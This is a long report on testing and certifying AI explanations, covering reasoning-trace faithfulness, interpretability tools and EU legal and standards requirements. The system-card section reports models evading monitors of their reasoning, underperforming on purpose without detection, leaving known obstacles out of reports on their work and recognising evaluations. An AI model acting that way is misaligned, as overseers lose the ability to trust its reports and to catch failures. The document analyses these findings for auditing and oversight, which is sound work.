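*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). The forecast was largely settled before the model began to write its reasoning. The probes also detected the influence of evidence that the reasoning left out, and gave a better-calibrated measure of confidence than the model's stated probability. For this type of forecaster, the written reasoning seems closer to a justification than to a record of how the model reached its forecast.

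Model updates make certification harder. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that a common form of training, which rewards only correct final answers, lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held up. A supplier who checked only accuracy after such an update would miss the drop in faithfulness.

### Checking what the explanation predicts

The third test treats the explanation as a claim about how the model behaves on other inputs. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a version for reasoning traces. The tester identifies the factors that the trace presents as decisive, builds a new input in which those factors differ, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies.

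Suppose the lender's model generates the explanation that an application was refused because of €9,000 of debt and that €6,000 would have been acceptable. The tester changes the debt to €6,000 and runs the model again. Because the model's output is sampled randomly, it might approve the edited application in seven runs out of ten, so the contract needs to define what counts as agreement with the explanation. Otherwise, the test works like checking a counterfactual for an ordinary scoring model.

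Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests of this type measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. They are right, but the objection matters less to an applicant than to an auditor. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a correct prediction of what the model would do, which this test checks. An auditor who suspects hidden discrimination also needs to know whether the explanation omits anything that influenced the decision. Its claims about debt can all be correct while it leaves out the applicant's postcode, and the tester will discover this only by thinking to change the postcode. A hint test checks for that kind of omission, but only for influences that the tester planted.

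This makes prediction on related inputs the best candidate for a contract with a lender. A supplier can also train a model to do well on such tests, as *Position* recommends. That would be welcome if the improvement is general, but the model might become consistent only on the types of altered input it was trained on, so the assessor should keep some types secret.

### What system cards report

Developers now publish measurements of this kind in system cards, the test reports released with a new model. They mostly report monitorability, which is how well a person or another model can detect a particular behaviour by reading the trace. *Lie to Me* notes that monitorability differs from faithfulness, because a trace that omits key factors can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor.

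OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a nearly thirty-page chapter on monitorability. It covers ordinary conditions, adversarial conditions in which OpenAI pushes the model to evade its monitors, and an external evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

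OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model reports that it had become better at controlling its own trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught, and could sometimes evade monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid coded messages in its reasoning, and stressed that the findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment besides reading the trace.

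OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, expects that monitoring reasoning traces will soon have little value where it matters most, though he says monitors with access to both the trace and the model's actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts.

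These measurements are more useful than a general promise of transparency, but they don't yet work as acceptance criteria. The main results are comparisons with an earlier model, and a buyer can't tell from "lower than GPT-5.6 Sol" whether the level is adequate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the decline, so it evidently didn't treat the previous level as a minimum. The company also chose most of the test environments and ran them itself, so the results are a first-party declaration except where the UK institute did its own evaluation. The November model came less than eleven weeks after the September one and had different results, so a certificate would soon have needed replacing.

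The finding about omitted obstacles is the easiest to turn into a requirement. A tester who removes a file that the task needs knows what the model's report should mention. A contract could require the model to mention the missing file in at least 95% of such reports, and a second assessor with the same tasks could repeat the test. This requirement would cover only one narrow kind of self-explanation, but an important one for a buyer who relies on a model's account of what it has done.

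### When a model recognises the test

All these criteria rely on the assumption that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. The reliability test does too, but a language model, unlike a pump or a disk drive, may respond to being tested, because its input often contains clues that a test is under way.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from a tool that translates Claude models' activations into text. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, the tool found signs 16% of the time that the model suspected it was being tested, although the model never wrote this down. The tool found such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had opted in.

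Suppose a model discloses a hint 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% of the time otherwise. If it suspects 26% of the tests, the assessor will measure a disclosure rate of 69%, somewhat higher than the rate of about 60% that users get. If a later version suspects every test, the measured rate will rise to 95% with no improvement in use. A larger sample wouldn't reveal the problem.

Nobody has shown that evaluation awareness changes disclosure rates by this much, and in some models it may not change them at all. But the certifier would have to show that it doesn't, which a test score alone can't do. In a September update to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and has to be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

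### Translating activations into text

If a model's own account is unreliable, an assessor might look inside the model instead. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but had found it difficult to give full accounts of the mechanisms. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

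Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Cammarata, of Goodfire, is less pessimistic about full accounts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), related research from the same company, evaluates descriptions of neurons partly by how well they predict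 when the neurons fire. If this approach holds up, an assessor could check many small claims about a network, but would still need to combine them to explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

The main translation tool at Anthropic is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training rewards a small average error, and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

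$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\text{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations lie an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.70. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This score is objective and easy to repeat, but the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. A case number identifies an applicant's file without describing anything in it. In principle, the two models could settle on "rabbit" as a code for debt and get an excellent score, much like the graph networks whose explanations were a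 code for the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit this risk by first training both models on ordinary summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far. They also use several other checks:

| Check | Result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation from the text | FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 | The text may identify the activation without describing it |
| Compare the text with the model's input | Some details are false, though the theme is usually right | Claims about reasoning have no such reference |
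| Edit the text, convert it back and feed the change into the model | A planned rhyme on "rabbit" changed about half the time | This was a single couplet |
| Compare inputs that look more and less like tests | More signs of evaluation awareness on tests than in real use | Nobody can observe the true rate |
| Have an auditing agent look for a hidden motive planted in a model | Success in 12% to 15% of attempts, against under 3% without NLAs | Researchers built the model for this purpose |

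The third check is the most direct evidence that the text is related to the model's behaviour. In the explanation of an unfinished couplet, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that NLA explanations become more informative with training, but their rate of false details doesn't fall. For the couplet, the NLA invented the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which anyone can check against the input. An invented claim that the model "suspects the applicant is lying" would be much harder to catch. The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it may fill in its own guesses about what the activation contains. *On the Monitorability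 of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its experiments don't separate these guesses from information in the activation.

One remedy is to make the intermediate step visible. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from an activation and then use a separate model to answer questions from that text. An assessor can compare the reconstructed text with the original, though this tests how well the tool recovers the input more than how well it recovers the model's reasons.

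For now, these tools are better suited to suggesting what to investigate than to certifying explanations. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, NLA explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Following this up, the researchers found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Anyone with access to the data could check this finding without trusting the NLA. Similarly, if a translated activation mentioned the applicant's postcode, an auditor of the lender's model could change the postcode and rerun the application. But the auditor would need access to the model's internals, which the developer of a closed model would have to grant.

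## What EU law requires of explanations

The EU's AI Act obliges companies to supply several kinds of explanation but does not specify how to measure their quality. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system or places it on the market, and a deployer is a company that uses a system under its own authority. For example, a bank that buys a credit scoring model is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

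The duties to explain apply to high-risk systems, which form two groups. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, hiring and biometric identification. The second group is defined by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

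| Provision | Who owes it to whom | When | Quality named in the text | Measure or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | Provider, to authorities and assessment bodies | Before the system goes on the market, with updates afterwards | "Clear and comprehensive" | The provider reports the metrics it used; no threshold |
| Article 13: transparency | Provider, to deployers | At the design stage, with instructions when the system ships | "Sufficiently transparent" | None |
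| Article 14: human oversight | Provider, to the deployer's staff who oversee the system | Throughout use | Staff can "correctly interpret" the output | None |
| Article 86: right to explanation | Deployer, to the affected person | After a decision, on request | "Clear and meaningful" | None, and no deadline |

### What providers must supply

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows the Act's original wording alongside the changes the European Commission proposed in 2025. Under Annex IV, the technical file must cover the system's general logic, its main design choices and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the output. For the loan model, the file might show that debt affects scores more than any other input does. This describes the model as a whole, and the refused applicant does not see it.

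Article 13 requires providers to design the system so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Where applicable, the instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 13's requirement of correctness applies to the instructions, not to the reasons the system displays for an individual applicant.

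Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system, such as the bank's loan officers. The provider must enable them to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning on the screen might make officers aware of the bias, but that wouldn't show that they reject more of the model's wrong recommendations.

Article 15 requires providers to declare in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, so a buyer at least receives a number. The law has no similar requirement for explanations.

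The law's vagueness about explanations is partly deliberate. EU product laws usually set broad requirements and leave the measures and test methods to harmonised standards, which technical committees can revise more easily than legislators can revise a law.

### Does Article 13 demand explainability?

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether a high-risk system must explain its individual outputs. Sovrano and colleagues read EU rules on disclosing how a model reaches its results as "implicitly" requiring explainable AI. Panigutti and colleagues, who analysed the Commission's original proposal in 2023, argued that the Act relies on documentation and human oversight, without mandating explainable AI or banning black-box systems.

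The disagreement is largely about what "interpret" means. Suppose the loan model gives an applicant a score of 45. On the narrow reading, an officer can interpret this score after learning from the manual that, say, 12% of applicants with such scores default. On the broad reading, the officer also needs to know which entries produced the score.

The AI Act's text supports the broad reading. Article 13 regulates how providers design the system, so a good manual can't make a system compliant if nobody could interpret its outputs. Article 14 refers to "interpretation tools and methods" that help staff understand the output. Staff also have little basis for overriding a score if they don't know what produced it.

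The phrase "where applicable" supports the narrow reading. The instructions have to cover a system's ability to explain its output only where applicable, so some lawful high-risk systems presumably don't have that ability. The legislators added this item after the 2021 proposal, so they considered explanations specifically and still did not require them in every case.

The narrow reading fits the wording somewhat better, but Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it properly, without specifying how. For some systems, a table of default rates may be enough. When software marks a scan as suspicious, however, a doctor may need to see which region prompted the mark to use the output properly. The duty to explain would then depend on how the system is used, and the provider would be the first to judge whether it applies.

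### Disclosing that it is AI

Article 50 is also called a transparency rule, but it concerns whether people are dealing with AI, not why a system produced an output. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists its four cases: systems that interact with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes or text on matters of public interest. These rules aren't limited to high-risk systems.

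If the bank's chatbot discloses that it is an AI and then refuses a loan without giving a reason, it has still met the first of these duties. Disclosure is a functional requirement, so a tester can check it in a minute.

The shared term "transparency" can cause confusion. In July 2026, the Commission published guidelines on "transparency obligations" (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). They cover the Article 50 duties and don't specify how interpretable a credit score has to be.

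### Who checks compliance

Under Article 40, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. Providers can't yet use this route for Articles 13 and 14. The only published standard for high-risk systems concerns quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. It gives a role to notified bodies, organisations that a member state has designated to perform third-party assessments.

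- For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider assesses its own system. No notified body takes part.
- For biometric systems, the provider can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- For products such as medical devices, the procedure in the product law applies, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. This often involves a notified body.

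The bank's credit model therefore gets a first-party declaration, as ISO/IEC 17000 defines it, and not a certification. The provider examines its own technical file, concludes that the system is "sufficiently transparent", and signs the declaration.

Notified bodies have much stronger powers. They can demand further tests and, if other means fail, obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. With that access, an assessor could run the checks on attributions and counterfactuals that an outsider can't. But the Act doesn't specify what results would be good enough, and credit scoring is outside notified bodies' remit.

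The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. A bank that retrains its model every month within documented limits could therefore avoid a new assessment even if applicants start to receive quite different reasons for its decisions.

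None of these procedures covers the right to explanation in Article 86. The assessment checks the provider's system against the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, normally before anyone uses it. That right arises later, when a deployer makes a decision about a person, and the decision may also depend on the deployer's staff and policies. A well-designed model could pass every check while the bank using it sends applicants meaningless explanations. Conformity with a harmonised standard under Article 40 also creates no presumption that a deployer has complied with Article 86.

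### The affected person's right

The current text of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

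"The main elements of the decision" could mean the bank's reasons or the factors behind the model's score. Suppose an applicant's debt lowers their score, and an officer refuses the loan because the score is below 60. The bank could explain that the model supplied the score, that the bank requires 60, and that the officer saw no reason to make an exception. This explanation covers the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it omits the debt. It is therefore hard to call meaningful, though no court has yet settled the point.

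If the bank has to give the model's reasons, it needs them from the provider. Article 13 may not require the provider to supply them, because it requires enough transparency for deployers to meet their obligations in one section of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A bank that buys its model would be wise to require the explanations it needs in the purchase contract.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already provides it for many credit decisions.

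### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The GDPR lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The organisation that controls the data normally has one month to respond. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much the organisation has to disclose.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and a Vienna court then had to determine what the company must do in practice.

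That court appointed an expert, who listed four minimum items:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify all this. With these items, which are about as much as an assessor could ask for, a customer who was good at maths could recompute her own score and check that the company had treated other people the same way.

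The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. Even if the calculation is complex, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

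That last suggestion describes a counterfactual, such as "with €6,000 of debt instead of €9,000, you would have scored 61". But the judgment doesn't specify which variations to report, so a lender could choose the counterfactual that suits it best.

The words "actually applied" are the closest EU law comes to requiring that explanations be faithful, and they resemble the US rule on adverse action notices. They mattered here because the information CK received suggested she was a good credit risk, although the operator had refused her. The Court required an explanation of the profiling that led to the refusal. Even a readable LIME approximation would seem to fail to meet this standard if it misdescribed the scoring model.

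The expert and the Court disagreed partly because they were solving different problems. The formula makes a score verifiable, but it is useless to most customers. A plain description helps them, although they would find it hard to verify. A certification scheme would need to give the formula to the assessor and the description to the customer.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law seemed to support this argument. As datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains, the law generally excluded access to personal data where disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret.

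The Court ruled out such a general exclusion. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes these proceedings as *in camera*, meaning behind closed doors.

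This lets an independent body examine the scoring formula without publishing it. But it works one dispute at a time, and only after somebody has complained. It also doesn't give the authority a test to apply to the formula.

### How the two rights fit together

The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The earlier *SCHUFA* judgment extended this to certain credit scores. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the duty to explain just because the lender made the final decision.

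AlgoSoc published an opinion piece on what Article 86 adds if the GDPR already provides a right to explanation. One likely answer is that it covers decisions where a person plays a real part. If a loan officer weighs the model's score against other evidence and refuses the loan, the decision may not be solely automated, but it is still based on the system's output.

BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet* should also apply to Article 86. Article 86 and the GDPR provision interpreted in that case both use "meaningful", and the Court derived the scope of the GDPR right from its purpose, which is to let people exercise their other rights. The argument seems convincing, though limited, because it would be odd if a bank could give a false account of its model's reasons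 just because an officer had reviewed the score.

BEUC also wants the explanation to help consumers spot breaches of the AI Act itself, such as ineffective human oversight or poor data quality. That is harder to find in the text, because Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of one decision. A letter to a refused applicant is also unlikely to reveal that the provider validated its model badly. BEUC calls for guidelines that would encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse to explain. It warns that the right could become a formality without them.

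### Turning the duties into scores

Sovrano and colleagues tried to connect these provisions to explanation methods. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each provision requires. The team then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

Within each category, the method's score is a weighted average:

$$w=\frac{\sum_s \lambda_s\,\text{score}(s)}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

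The weight $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The final score is the average over the categories that the provision requires. A method is excluded if it gives the wrong kind of explanation, for example by explaining only single decisions when the provision requires a description of the whole model.

For Article 86, SHAP scores 5 out of 5 (1.00) on both required faithfulness properties, 4 out of 5 (0.80) on stability and on resistance to manipulation, and 3 out of 5 (0.60) on using few features. The average is 0.80. LIME's corresponding scores are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.60, for an average of 0.40.

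| Method | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| RuleSHAP (rules extracted with SHAP's help) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 0.68 | 0.53 | Excluded |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.67 | 0.61 | Excluded |
| Partial dependence plots (average effect of each feature) | Excluded | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.30 | Excluded |

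Sovrano and colleagues published the three highest totals for each provision, and the other totals in the table follow from their ratings and formula. They recommend SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence for the technical file, with simpler rules or decision trees as summaries.

The researchers disclose that ChatGPT drafted the ratings. They then checked the drafts against the literature and changed every rating. They also acknowledge that the ratings are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods, that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance, and that nobody has yet tested the framework on real deployments.

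The ranking didn't change when the researchers raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the ratings or the equal weighting of the three categories. For Article 86, Anchors would beat SHAP by 0.76 to 0.75 if using few features counted for half of the total and the other two categories for a quarter each. A lawyer could defend that weighting by arguing that refused applicants mainly need a short explanation.

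SHAP's perfect faithfulness scores are also debatable, since even exact Shapley values did badly on some faithfulness tests of the earlier loan model. DiCE scores well below SHAP under Article 86, even though it produces counterfactuals, the only form of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested might suffice under the GDPR.

The legal side of the mapping also involves judgment. Article 86 mentions neither stability nor the number of features, but the framework treats both as mandatory. Faithfulness is easier to derive from the article's word "meaningful", since a false explanation is unlikely to help anyone contest a decision.

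The framework works as a checklist because it makes lawyers and engineers write down which properties they think the law requires, but it isn't an acceptance criterion. A method rated lowest on every property would still score 0.20, and neither the law nor the paper shows whether 0.40 is a pass.

### New dates, and who escapes the duties

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Articles 11, 13 and 14 will apply to Annex III systems, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that Annex I covers from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

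Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 because it isn't among the postponed provisions. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. An applicant refused by a bank could argue that Article 86 refers directly to systems listed in Annex III, and the bank could reply that no such system is legally high-risk yet. The bank's argument looks stronger, but the amending regulation doesn't address the question. The postponement doesn't affect the GDPR right.

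The new dates also widen an exemption. The Act doesn't apply to operators of a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules began to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. It is unclear whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

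The regulation left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 and of Annex IV unchanged. Article 11 now lets small mid-cap companies, as well as smaller firms, submit a simplified technical file. A new provision allows the Commission to limit some duties, including those in Articles 11, 13 and 14, for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, possibly including medical devices. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and duties this affects.

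Guidelines haven't filled the gaps so far. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. The draft isn't binding, and it notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, are also preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that they could adopt a final version by the end of the year.

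## What standards bodies have written

EU law relies on harmonised standards to turn phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" into measures and tests. Standards bodies have written extensively about transparency and explainability since 2021. Their documents name most of the properties a buyer would care about, but no published document requires an explanation to reach a stated level of accuracy.

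By convention, these documents use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. An assessor can fail a system for breaching a requirement, but not for ignoring a recommendation.

### NIST's four principles

In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report numbered IR 8312. Its principles are:

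- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful.** The intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

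A loan model that gives random reasons for its refusals satisfies NIST's first principle, which doesn't require the reasons to be correct or intelligible. The third principle is close to faithfulness, and NIST separates it from the accuracy of the decision. According to NIST's report, decision accuracy had established metrics, while researchers were still developing metrics for explanation accuracy. Researchers now have dozens of these, but different metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

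The fourth principle goes beyond explanations. In NIST's example, a system that classifies birds receives a picture of an apple and should report that it can't find a bird. A tester could similarly give the lender's model applications from people whose credit history is entirely foreign, but the developer would still decide how much confidence is "sufficient".

NIST also compared the principles with what is known about people, who often give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions. This comparison could one day help justify a threshold. For example, a bank might require its model's reasons to be at least as accurate as its loan officers', if it could score both.

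### IEEE 7001 and its levels

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, aims to set "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems. It covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the highest level). A buyer can use the scales to grade an existing system or to specify a new one, for example by requiring level 3 for loan officers and level 1 for the public.

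The scale for users runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works and how it should behave in example situations |
| 2 | The same information as interactive training material |
| 3 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what the system just did |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what the system would do in a hypothetical situation |
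| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user's needs and context |

Suppose a bank's contract requires level 3. An officer sees a refusal, presses a button and reads "debt too high, credit history too short". A tester can confirm that the button works and that the answer is brief, immediate and about the latest application. These are checks on functions, and a system that picked its two reasons at random would pass them all.

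The random system would still violate the standard's definition of transparency, which requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. But the level doesn't include a test of honesty, so two assessors who suspected the system would have to invent one.

Level 4 is easier to check. If the officer enters a debt of €6,000 and the system answers that it would then approve the loan, the tester can submit that application and see whether it is approved. The standard doesn't set a minimum share of correct answers, but a contract could add one in one line. The scale measures the kind of information a user gets, so a system at level 4 could be less accurate than one at level 3.

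### Transparency as a quality, and a list of what to disclose

ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, adapts the general software quality model to AI systems and adds several qualities, including robustness and transparency. It defines transparency as the "degree to which appropriate information about the AI system is communicated to stakeholders". It doesn't list explainability as a separate quality.

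The standard lists transparency twice, under usability as a property of the product and under satisfaction as a property of the product in use, and the choice between them affects testing. A tester who followed the satisfaction entry might hand out a questionnaire, but people's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether they can predict what the model will do. The standard provides vocabulary for specifying and measuring quality. The word "degree" suggests a scale, but the standard leaves users to set the pass mark. ISO/IEC is working on a new edition, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

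ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), helps clarify the word "appropriate". It sorts the information that someone might disclose into four levels: the context of use, the system, the model and the data. Serwano, in *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, describes the purpose of transparency as helping stakeholders understand how an AI system is developed and used. This is much broader than explaining one refusal. A bank could disclose where its training data came from, how it tested the model and who maintains it, without disclosing anything about a particular applicant.

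BSI, Britain's national standards body, presented the proposal for this standard for comment. The proposal described forms for different audiences, each with a selection of items from the taxonomy, and compared them to Google's model cards, which are short data sheets about a model. An empty field in such a form makes an omission easy to spot, but the form can't show whether a completed field is accurate.

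### A catalogue of methods

Of these documents, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) covers explanations in the most detail. It is a technical specification, numbered TS 6254. ISO publishes technical specifications when a subject is still developing or when it can't yet get agreement on a full international standard. According to its abstract, the document "describes approaches and methods" and gives guidance on when they apply.

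It starts with what different stakeholders want from an explanation. They include users, developers, auditors, regulators and the "AI subject", who in the loan example is the applicant. It then covers each stage of a system's life, including re-evaluation and retirement, and presents a taxonomy with properties such as the audience's expertise and the explanation's scope, completeness and depth. Several of these properties correspond to the blanks in Köhl and colleagues' definition, so a buyer could use the taxonomy to fill them in.

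Judging by the page numbers in the ISO/IEC contents list, explanation methods took priority over evaluation. The catalogue of methods runs from page 23 to page 47 and includes post-hoc methods, inherently interpretable components and models that generate rationales. The clause on evaluating the "explainability component" runs from page 11 to page 13. That may be enough space to name the main types of evaluation, but it is hardly enough to specify the group sizes, replacement values and reference profiles that can reverse the result of a faithfulness test.

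An annex in a March 2025 ISO/IEC draft covers what can go wrong with explanations, under headings that include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, security and privacy, and "excessive persuasion". A buyer could turn the last into a useful requirement, since an explanation should be less persuasive when the model is wrong. However, the annex is "informative", which in a standard means that it contains no requirements.

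### Eight guiding questions

DIN, the German standards institute, published *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026) in August. DIN SPEC 91528, as it is numbered, came out of a faster procedure that doesn't need the full consensus behind a regular German standard. Its 78 pages provide a method for working out what a given system should disclose, organised around eight guiding questions. For the loan model, the answers might be:

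| Guiding question | Possible answer for the lender |
|---|---|
| What, or which content? | The entries that lowered the score most |
| Why? | So that the applicant can correct an error or improve the next application |
| Which impact? | The applicant doesn't get the loan |
| Who provides it? | The bank, using output from the model's supplier |
| Who receives it? | A refused applicant with no financial training |
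| How? | A letter in plain language |
| When? | With the refusal |
| Which context? | One reading at home, without help |

This is a good way to start a requirement. Unlike Köhl and colleagues' definition, the questions distinguish the supplier from the bank. The bank also has to write down the purpose to answer them, which Shanklin and colleagues consider necessary for choosing a faithfulness test. DIN also works through other cases, including the items in Article 13 of the AI Act and a dermatology app. But the eight questions don't include "How accurate?", so a lender could answer them all in good faith and still send out letters with the wrong reasons.

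A contract writer can compare the published documents on two points:

| Document | Force of the wording | Measure or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8312 | Voluntary principles | None |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | "Shall" for whichever level the buyer selects | Levels 0 to 5, graded by kind of information |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Mostly definitions | Names the quality without a pass mark |
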